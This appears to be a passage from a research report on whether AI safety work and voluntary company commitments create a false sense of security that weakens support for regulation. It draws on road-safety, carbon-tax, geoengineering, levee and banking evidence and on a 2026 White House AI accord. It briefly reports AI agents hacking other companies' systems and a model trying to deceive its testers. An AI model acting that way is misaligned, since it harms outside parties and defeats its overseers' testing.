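| Warnings on false headlines | Yes | Little | Mainly other people | Yes, with unmarked headlines |

Knowing about the protection seems to matter. Drivers who heard an explanation of their brakes drove faster than usual, but the others didn't. The main exception is the helmet result, which is among the least certain. But knowledge isn't enough by itself to make people take more risk, since the men on PrEP knew what they were taking and mostly didn't change their behavior.

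The experiments provide less evidence on the other two conditions. Taxi drivers can earn more by driving faster, but nobody compared them with drivers who couldn't. The simulator experiment shows that people take more care when accidents cost them more, but not what they do when a safety measure lets them profit from putting strangers at risk, which is the case that matters most for AI.

Few of the experiments separate the effect of a false belief in being protected from the effect of a correct one. To do that with brakes, researchers would need four groups, because drivers with the new brakes and drivers without them would each have to be split into those who believe they have them and those who don't. The drivers who wrongly believe they have the new brakes would show the effect of false security alone. Such an experiment could be dangerous on a public road, and a similar one on HIV prevention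 would be unethical because it would involve falsely telling people that a drug protects them.

### From individuals to companies and governments

None of these experiments can show how large *r* is for an AI company. A company's decisions involve managers, engineers and lawyers who may disagree about the risk, and it answers to investors who gain from a release. It also employs people to assess its safeguards, so it may respond more strongly than drivers who barely know what brakes they have. But it may have rules that stop one overconfident person from acting alone.

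Trials that randomly assign protection to individuals also can't measure some of the effects of competition. When a few taxi drivers get better brakes, the rest of the city's traffic stays much the same. But if every AI developer receives the same safety technique, each has to respond to what its rivals do with it.

Governments are even harder to study with experiments. There are few of them, they copy one another, and nobody can give safety research to half of them and keep it from the rest. A government reassured by the research may respond only years later, by not passing a law. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or months, and none exposed people to a small chance of an enormous disaster, so they can't show how officials would weigh that kind of risk.

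## Experiments and surveys on support for regulation

Researchers can still test part of how governments respond by telling some voters or officials about a voluntary safety effort and then asking everyone whether they want a law. If the people who heard about the effort want the law less, the effort has a drawback, even if it also reduces the danger. Most of these experiments are about the environment, where companies and governments have long offered mild measures alongside or instead of strict ones.

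### When companies regulate themselves

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict regulation by adopting modest rules of their own. They ran experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

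Activists and officials, who know more about the subject than most voters, may push less for strict regulation after an industry makes a weak promise, even if they recognise that it is weak. An activist with little time may reasonably turn to an industry that has promised nothing, and an official may prefer a modest programme that starts now to a strict law that takes years.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes two studies with a partly opposite result. When companies announced changes to their own practices, public support for a law requiring those practices sometimes rose, depending on people's political orientation. This may be because the announcement makes people notice a problem they hadn't thought needed a law.

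The two sets of experiments may not conflict, because they measured support for different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules much stricter than the firms' own programmes. The other studies measured support for laws that would make all firms do what some had already agreed to do. If both results hold for AI, a voluntary promise to hire outside auditors could make it easier to pass a law requiring audits but harder to pass one requiring a licence before release.

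A voluntary programme may also only postpone a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of companies, regulators and boycotts, shows that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay in regulating a factory whose pollution is constant does the same harm each year, but if AI becomes more dangerous each year, each year of delay does more harm than the last.

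### A carbon tax and a cheaper alternative

Six experiments published in 2019 show more precisely how a mild measure can weaken support for a strict one. The strict measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. The mild one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. The government would have electricity companies enrol households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out.

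In the first experiment, 201 Americans read about both policies and then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, while the others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, even though the second group could have chosen both.

Later experiments varied the wording, the order of the decisions and the type of policy. In some, people decided on one policy before they heard about the other. The researchers also tried two retirement policies: an expansion of social security and a nudge that enrolled workers in a savings plan. The table compares support for the strict policy with and without a nudge.

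| What people decided on | People compared | Support with no nudge on offer, or before the nudge | Support with the nudge on offer, or after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, costs played down | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| Carbon tax, with a green nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
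| Carbon tax, with a retirement nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Social security, policy-school graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Several of the differences could individually be due to chance, but support fell in every comparison except the one with an unrelated nudge. The researchers pooled the environmental experiments and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. This effect is modest but large enough to matter in a close vote.

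Support for the tax fell when people were also offered a nudge aimed at the same problem, but not when they were offered the retirement nudge. This rules out the explanation that people disliked approving two policies at once, since either nudge would then have reduced support. Considering the tax first did not make people less willing to accept the nudge afterwards.

The 641 policy-school graduates responded much as the general public did. Just over half of them had held jobs that influenced public policy, and within that group the nudge significantly reduced support for both the carbon tax and the expansion of social security.

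The final experiment tested two ways to remove the effect. Among people who considered the nudge first without further information, 60% supported the tax. Support was 72% among those who also read that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 73% among those told that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message made the nudge less popular.

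A false sense of security partly explains why offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. People rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, though it would achieve much less, and correcting this error restored support for the tax. But even people who knew the tax would do more were less likely to choose it when the nudge was available. The researchers suggest that people want to avoid the cost of the tax and that the nudge lets them hope for a cheap solution. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Making the tax sound cheaper removed the effect in the final experiment, but making it sound more expensive in an earlier one didn't enlarge the effect.

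A law on AI would cost most voters less directly than a carbon tax, so they may have less reason to look for an excuse to avoid it. AI companies, and officials who expect AI to bring growth or military power, have more to lose from strict rules and may be easier to persuade that a voluntary measure is enough. But all the carbon-tax decisions were hypothetical, so nobody knows how far the effect would carry over to a real legislature.

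### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Many climate researchers have worried that merely discussing it would weaken efforts to cut emissions, a problem they call moral hazard. Researchers have tested this worry many times, and it is similar to the argument about AI safety work.

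Experiments and surveys have mostly found little sign of a false sense of security. Merk and Wagner ran an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people and measured whether messages about solar geoengineering, or about removing carbon dioxide from the air, changed their support for a large American environmental charity. Compared with ordinary messages about climate change, these messages mostly neither raised nor lowered support. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme framings.

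*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a policy brief based largely on an earlier article by Wagner and Merk, had called crowding out "clearly real" and predicted that vested interests would use geoengineering as one more reason to do too little about emissions. The Facebook experiment weakens the claim about the public, but it doesn't test the one about vested interests. An oil company could cite geoengineering to argue against a law even if no voter changed their mind about the law.

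Another online experiment, with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans, compared people who read about solar geoengineering with people who read about climate change in general or about something else. It found no significant effect on donations to climate charities, clicks on links to petitions, support for a carbon tax or intentions to reduce emissions. The sample was large enough that an effect as big as the one in the carbon-tax experiments should have shown up.

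Other researchers have used games with real stakes. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* describes games in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering. In these games and a similar one, the prospect of geoengineering either did not change how much players invested in cutting emissions or increased it. The harm came from players who expected others to invest less, so a belief in moral hazard can do damage even when the prospect of geoengineering does not itself reduce investment.

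At least two differences could explain why a green nudge weakened support for strict policy when geoengineering mostly didn't. People in the carbon-tax experiments could adopt the nudge immediately, whereas geoengineering is a distant prospect that no participant could choose. Geoengineering also sounds dangerous, so learning that scientists are considering dimming the sun may convince people that the climate problem is worse than they thought.

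AI safety work produces both types of news. When a company announces that it has strengthened its safeguards and hired an auditor, people hear of something cheap, reassuring and already under way, much like the nudge. When researchers report that a model has tried to deceive its testers, or that nobody knows how to control much more capable systems, the news is more like news about geoengineering. If the comparison holds, published commitments are more likely than research on dangers to weaken support for laws.

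### Attitudes to AI companies and AI laws

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have told some people about AI companies' safety commitments and then asked everyone how strictly governments should regulate the companies. The closest is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the American public. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had feelings. Some learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some that it had none, and the rest learned nothing about safeguards. Everyone then said how much they supported the project. But these safeguards protected the AI from people, and support for a company's project is different from opposition to a law.

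*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a seven-country survey that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference. This suggests that safety work would have to make AI seem less risky to weaken people's support for a law, and that improving their opinion of the companies might not be enough.

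*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted their government more were more supportive of both mild and strict rules for AI, a link the seven-country survey didn't find. High trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. Both surveys record associations, so they don't show whether trust changes people's views on regulation or whether people who dislike regulation find it easier to trust AI.

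The seven-country survey also included an experiment in which people compared hypothetical schemes for governing AI. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, international rules to national ones, and safety to innovation. Most people would therefore not choose voluntary commitments. But people in the carbon-tax experiments also liked the tax until they saw an easier option, so people who prefer government rules may not keep demanding them once companies have made such commitments.

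An inexpensive experiment could largely settle whether company safety commitments weaken support for regulation by creating a false sense of security. Researchers would describe a real set of commitments to two groups, telling only the second that nobody can enforce them, and tell a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone whether they support a law making the commitments compulsory and whether they support a licensing law. If the commitments weaken support for licensing only in the first group, which wasn't told that they are unenforceable, the cause is a false sense of security.

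### What polls show

Americans' concern about AI was high and apparently rising in the surveys available for late 2026. If safety work had reassured the public, concern should have fallen as the work grew. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. If each survey questioned about 1,000 people, chance alone could produce a difference of around four points, so the rise is probably real but may be smaller than six points.

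Other polls from the same weeks give single readings, which show the level of concern but not its direction:

- In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
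- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.
- In October, 57% called AI bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, according to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

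Someone can be concerned about a threat without thinking it a high risk, so the two questions would probably have produced different answers even on the same day. The gap between 73% and 33% therefore doesn't mean that fear of extinction halved within a month.

Even a well-measured trend in support for regulation can't show whether safety work reassures people, because too much else changed at the same time. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, executives at the companies building the most powerful models called for a slowdown, and data centres became an issue in election campaigns. If these events raised support for regulation by twelve points and news of safety work lowered it by six, polls would show the same six-point rise as if the events had added six points and the news had had no effect.

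Safety work may also have contributed to the rise, since some of the worrying news came from companies investigating and publishing their own failures. Many people may have heard nothing about this work. A survey that questioned the same people before and after a prominent announcement, and recorded who had heard of it, would be more informative than separate samples. It would still have to account for differences between people who follow AI news and those who don't.

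The polls make it hard to believe the simple version of the argument, in which safety work reassures the public. Years of safety teams, published commitments and model tests had not made most Americans feel safe by the autumn of 2026. Navigator Research also found that people most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI, so what companies say about themselves may not easily reassure them.

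A false sense of security could still matter among lawmakers. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. He had resisted calls to slow development because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. If officials are less worried than voters, or worried about other things, public demand may have little effect on policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on the safety of the most capable AI models. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord has no legal force, though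 Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing.

The accord resembles the voluntary programmes that Malhotra and colleagues tested, including in how much of the industry it covers. They found the strongest effect when every company in an industry joined, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the leaders of every major American lab had committed to the accord. However, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon among those who attended the meeting but didn't sign.

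The signatories also wanted the accord to reassure people. In a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. That confidence would be a false sense of security if people assumed that the auditors can stop a release or that the government has checked the results, because the accord provides for neither.

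In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and information sharing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept them. Twelve received credit for advancing safety research, five for reporting safety evaluations, and only two for sharing information with the government. The paper concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and a way for the public to verify them.

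Even so, voluntary promises didn't prevent all binding rules. Illinois and California passed binding AI laws in 2026, three years after the first White House commitments and after the largest developers had published safety frameworks. OpenAI called for mandatory rules that year. A company relying on its own promises to avoid regulation would have little reason to ask for it, unless it expected a law anyway and hoped to shape it, or wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

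The state laws don't show how strict they would have been without companies' voluntary commitments. Such a commitment could lead a legislature to require reporting instead of a licence, and the published record would show only that the legislature had passed a law.

The accord may be a result of Trump's reluctance to regulate AI rather than a cause of it, because he had already called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown. If he would have refused to support a strict federal law anyway, the accord did not take the place of one and may have added some protection. It could do more harm in Congress, where a member who is undecided about a law can now say that the companies have already agreed to controls.

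A calculation with invented numbers shows how much harm of this kind would outweigh the accord's benefits. Suppose that, without the accord, there is a 40% chance of a binding law that would halve the risk from AI. The expected risk is then 80% of its present level. If the accord cuts the risk by 10%, it does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of the law to below about 22%. If it cuts the risk by only 2%, it does more harm than good if it lowers that chance to below about 37%.

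The accord could also make a law more likely. Its text says it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, and the experiments on company announcements suggest that people may support a law requiring what companies already do. Whether such a law would be an improvement depends on what it replaces. Congress could turn the four steps into law and then decide that no further legislation is needed.

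Since October, the government has added dates but no legal obligations. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. On 3 December it met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

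These dates make it easier to check whether the companies do what they promised, but not whether the controls work, because a company can hire an auditor on time and give it little access. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a November news report, describes a government that will depend on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced AI systems itself. Until then, officials can't easily tell how far the risk has fallen, and the companies, which are best placed to correct an overestimate, would gain from it.

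## Records of roads, floods and banks

Most of the experiments on protected people were too short to show what happens once people get used to a protection, and too small to detect a change in deaths. Accident records cover whole countries for decades and include thousands of deaths. But nobody assigned the protection at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

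### Peltzman and the car-safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that without such devices 20% more people would die on the roads each year.

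In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman compared this prediction with records of road deaths. He estimated how deaths had varied with incomes and other factors before the rules, projected the pattern forward, and found almost no gap between projected and actual deaths. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses had offset the benefit almost completely, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1 in the formula for overall risk.

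Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises the theory behind this result. In this theory, drivers choose how intensely to drive by weighing the time they save, which they can use to earn money, against the loss they would suffer in a crash. Better protection reduces that loss, so they drive more riskily. Robertson rejected both the theory and the conclusion.

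Peltzman's result depends heavily on his projection of how many people would have died without the rules. If 50,000 people die in a year with the rules in force, a projection of 50,000 means the rules saved nobody, while a projection of 60,000 means they saved 10,000, as many as the engineers predicted. Critics who rechecked his data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for years before the rules.

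Later studies mostly found much less offset. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger.

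### Seat-belt laws

American states began requiring seat belts at different times, starting in December 1984, so researchers can compare states with and without a law in the same year. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used records from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, pedestrian deaths should rise.

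People are more likely to wear a seat belt when driving is dangerous, which can make it look as if belts cause deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, under which police could fine only drivers they had stopped for another offence, raised it by about 11.

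Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. They found no significant change in deaths among people outside cars. They also repeated some of the analyses that had seemed to show compensation, and the effect disappeared once they corrected for the misleading correlation.

The federal government had expected the same rise in belt use to save 5,536 lives. Careless driving might explain part of the shortfall, since belted drivers who speed give up some of their own protection. The shortfall could also arise because cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them.

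A result that isn't statistically significant can't rule out a small increase in pedestrian deaths, but an increase large enough to cancel the benefit is very unlikely. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so deaths in this group would have had to rise by 30% to 60% to cancel the 1,500 to 3,000 lives saved.

After the Canadian province of Newfoundland introduced a seat belt law, belt use there rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law. Researchers measured speed, following distance, stopping at amber lights and turning in front of oncoming traffic in both provinces. The changes were similar, except that drivers in Newfoundland became slower on expressways.

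*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's results and added data up to 2019. The stronger laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, and deaths outside cars didn't rise in the main analyses. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, switching from a weaker law to a stronger one was associated with significantly more deaths outside cars in three of four analyses. Drivers may therefore have compensated somewhat, though too little to show up consistently.

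### Crashes that never happen

Police accident records can make a safety device look better than it is. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that researchers who use only these records can't see how a device changes the chance of having a crash. Suppose a group of drivers without seat belts has 1,000 crashes, and 100 of the drivers die. Belts halve the chance of dying in a crash, so the records show a 50% benefit. But if feeling safer leads the same group to have 1,500 crashes, 75 drivers die, and deaths have fallen by only 25%. Tests of how often an AI model gives a harmful answer have the same gap, because they don't count how many more people will use the model once it has passed.

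Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, avoided this problem by including drivers who hadn't crashed. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and anti-lock brakes were becoming common. In that time, 271 drivers changed to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both. Neither device significantly changed the chance of a collision or an injury, and Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips.

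This inference is shaky because the sample contained only 16 accidents in which someone was visibly injured or killed. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, but the margin of error runs from a cut of nearly 70% to an increase of nearly 30%. Winston and colleagues infer considerable compensation from the gap between 20% and an engineering prediction of up to 40%, but elsewhere in the paper they give 40% as the prediction for deaths and 20% for injuries. If 20% is the right comparison, there is no gap. They also had no data on driving speeds.

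### Racing drivers

Researchers have found clearer signs of compensation in motor racing. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation, is well suited to studying the effect because the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, safety equipment is compulsory and races rarely take place in the wet.

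Sobel and Nesbit analysed NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993 in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). They concluded that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but that total injuries still fell, according to a passage quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). If the improvement means 10% less risk from the same driving, and recklessness raises risk in proportion, *r* is at most about 0.35, so racing drivers would keep most of the benefit.

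Drivers may stay safer partly by shifting risk to other people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. According to Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), the rule concerned the HANS device, which supports a driver's head and neck in a crash but does not protect people beside the track.

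*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that drivers' behavior fully offset Formula One's safety changes from 1963 to 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash easier to survive. Safeguards that limit the damage from an accident may therefore make people less careful to avoid one.

Econlib quotes Geoff Smith, president of the Roush Racing team, who said that a "false sense of security" had lulled drivers into risky moves. NASCAR's top three series had gone five years without a death. But the drivers may have judged their own danger correctly. Smith had reason to object either way, because a team has to repair its cars.

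A likely reason for the difference between racing and ordinary driving is that racing drivers gain more from going faster, which is consistent with Trammell's model. A racing driver who takes a risk may win the race, while a commuter saves a few minutes and may get a fine. But racing drivers also know much more about their equipment, which could also explain the difference, and none of these studies separates the two explanations.

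Skydiving also fits the pattern. Equipment has become far more reliable, yet the death rate per participant has stayed roughly constant, largely because many skydivers switched to small, fast parachutes. They jump for excitement, and the risk itself provides much of what they gain.

### Cars that partly drive themselves

Partly automated cars can steer and keep their distance from other traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The system is safe only if drivers pay attention, but the better it works, the less reason they have to do so.

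In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. NHTSA warned that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate the system's abilities and trust it too much. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls on driver attention, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

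These findings show that a false sense of security can kill people, but they don't show that Autopilot increased deaths overall. Showing that would require knowing how many crashes the same drivers would have had on the same roads without it. In July 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, which suggests it was mainly a convenience.

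Maheshri and Winston, by contrast, cite credible evidence that even low levels of autonomous safety technology can reduce accidents and deaths. The findings may differ because drivers learn to rely on some technologies more than others. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, so drivers get little practice at relying on it. A system that steers for an hour without trouble can convince the driver that watching the road is unnecessary.

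### Building behind levees

Unlike drivers, who are constantly reminded of danger, people who live behind a levee may go decades without a reminder. A levee, a raised bank that keeps a river off the land beside it, stops the smaller floods that used to come every few years, so people build on the dry land. When a flood rises above the levee or breaks through it, more homes are in the way. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White described how flood protection could encourage building, and later researchers called this the levee effect.

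Raymond Burby applied the idea to New Orleans in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006). He argued that federal efforts to make dangerous land safe had encouraged development there and so made a larger disaster possible. Federal insurance rules can add to the problem by letting levees take the place of insurance. Owners behind a levee usually don't have to buy flood insurance if the levee meets the standard for a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year.

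Ding and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* that urban growth on floodplains across the United States sped up by 62% after levee construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The levees may not have caused all of the difference, because towns that expect to grow have more reason to build levees.

An example with invented numbers shows how the extra construction affects flood losses. Suppose a town has $100 million of property on a floodplain. Each year there is a 10% chance of a small flood that destroys a fifth of the property and a 1% chance of a large flood that destroys three-fifths, so the average loss is $2.6 million a year. The town then builds a levee that stops every small flood but no large ones.

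| Property on the floodplain | Levee? | Average loss per year | Loss in a large flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | No | $2.6 million | $60 million |
| $100 million | Yes | $0.6 million | $60 million |
| $200 million | Yes | $1.2 million | $120 million |
| $433 million | Yes | $2.6 million | $260 million |
| $500 million | Yes | $3.0 million | $300 million |

If the town doubles the property behind its levee, its average loss is still less than half of what it was without the levee, but a large flood does twice the damage. The average loss exceeds its old level only if property grows more than 4.3-fold. People who say the levee reduces average losses and people who say it makes the worst floods more damaging can therefore both be right. Which effect matters more depends on whether the town could recover from a $120 million flood.

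None of this requires a false belief. A family may know that the levee will fail one day and decide that cheap land near the river is worth the risk. But residents can easily misjudge that risk, because the town has a 74% chance of getting through any 30 years without a large flood. After decades without one, they may conclude that the levee stops every flood, when none has yet been large enough to get past it.

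### Calm markets

Banks can also mistake a quiet period for a safe one. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, compared financial crises with stock market volatility (how much prices move) across 60 countries and about two centuries. The level of volatility didn't predict crises, but banking crises were more likely after unusually low volatility. Low volatility also tended to precede a build-up of credit, which suggests that lenders and borrowers take more risk when markets are calm. The economist Hyman Minsky had argued that stability leads to instability for this reason.

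A bank can take more risk in calm times without anyone deciding to be less careful. Suppose it limits a trading desk's holdings so that an ordinary daily price movement would lose no more than $2 million. If prices usually move by 2% a day, the desk can hold $100 million of shares. If the usual movement falls to 1%, it can hold $200 million under the same rule. When the usual movement returns to 2%, the desk can lose $4 million on an ordinary day. The bank followed its rule throughout, but the rule was wrong to use recent calm as a measure of future danger.

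Complicated products can hide the danger further. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how new financial technology before the 2008 crisis gave people both a reason and a way to underrate and conceal risk. More generally, it warns that organisations often estimate the chance of disaster by multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components, then ignore the tiny result. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 2,000 times.

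The banking record is only indirect evidence about safety work, because low market volatility may not result from any effort to protect people. Danielsson and colleagues show that people take more risk when danger seems low, but they don't show that a particular protective measure caused this.

### Websites that bought a trust seal

A safety label can mislead people even if it doesn't change anyone's behavior. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known company certifying that sites handled users' data properly. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, judged by problems such as spam and harmful downloads.

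The seal probably didn't make these sites worse. Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe did little checking, and dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable than well-known shops did. Economists call this adverse selection. Most sites with a seal were still trustworthy, but visitors were wrong to take the seal as a good sign. Members of a stricter programme run by the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than other sites.

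The same could happen with voluntary certificates for AI systems. If an auditor passes almost everyone who pays, the developers with the worst reputations have the most reason to apply. A certificate avoids this problem if dangerous systems fail often enough that their developers don't apply, or if the law requires every developer to take the same test.

### An old argument against protection

People have long opposed safety measures by claiming that they backfire, as opponents of safety equipment on trains did in the nineteenth century. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman called this the perversity thesis, that an attempt to improve something will make it worse. He found it used against many reforms over two centuries, which is a good reason to be suspicious when someone uses it without evidence. Hirschman distinguished it from the futility thesis, that a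 reform will change nothing. Peltzman's conclusion about road deaths is closer to futility, and even that was too pessimistic. Road deaths per person in the United States fell by more than half between the start of federal regulation and 2012.

The false-security argument can be overused and still be right in some cases, as it is for levees. Its defenders can also reply, as Trammell does, that short studies may miss compensation. A researcher who measured flood damage two years after a levee was finished would record only the benefit, because hardly anyone would have built behind it yet.

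People can take a long time to adjust to a change in how dangerous the roads seem. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, the roads seemed more dangerous and drivers took more care. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to normal within about six weeks. Road deaths also fell, and took about two years to return to normal. A study of only the first month would have greatly overstated the lasting benefit.

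But the reply that compensation takes time fails for seat belts. When Anderson and colleagues followed the effects of stronger seat belt laws over time, one set of estimates showed deaths inside cars falling by about 4.5% in the first year and 8% after four years or more. If drivers had slowly become careless, the benefit should have shrunk. Anyone who says compensation is still to come should say how long it will take and where it will appear, such as in new houses behind a levee, because otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

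### What turns partial offset into net harm

In most of the road studies, people gave up only part of the safety they had gained. A safety measure is more likely to increase total harm when people rarely learn that they have become careless. A driver who follows too closely will soon have to brake hard, but a bank can lend recklessly for years and report record profits. Even frequent warnings don't help if people dismiss them. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they repeatedly discounted the incidents.

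The result also depends on who pays for the harm. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that car insurance led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers had less to lose from an accident. Even an uninsured company may not pay for all the harm it causes, because it can't pay more than it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists this limit, competition and the hope of a government bailout among the reasons AI developers may take too little care.

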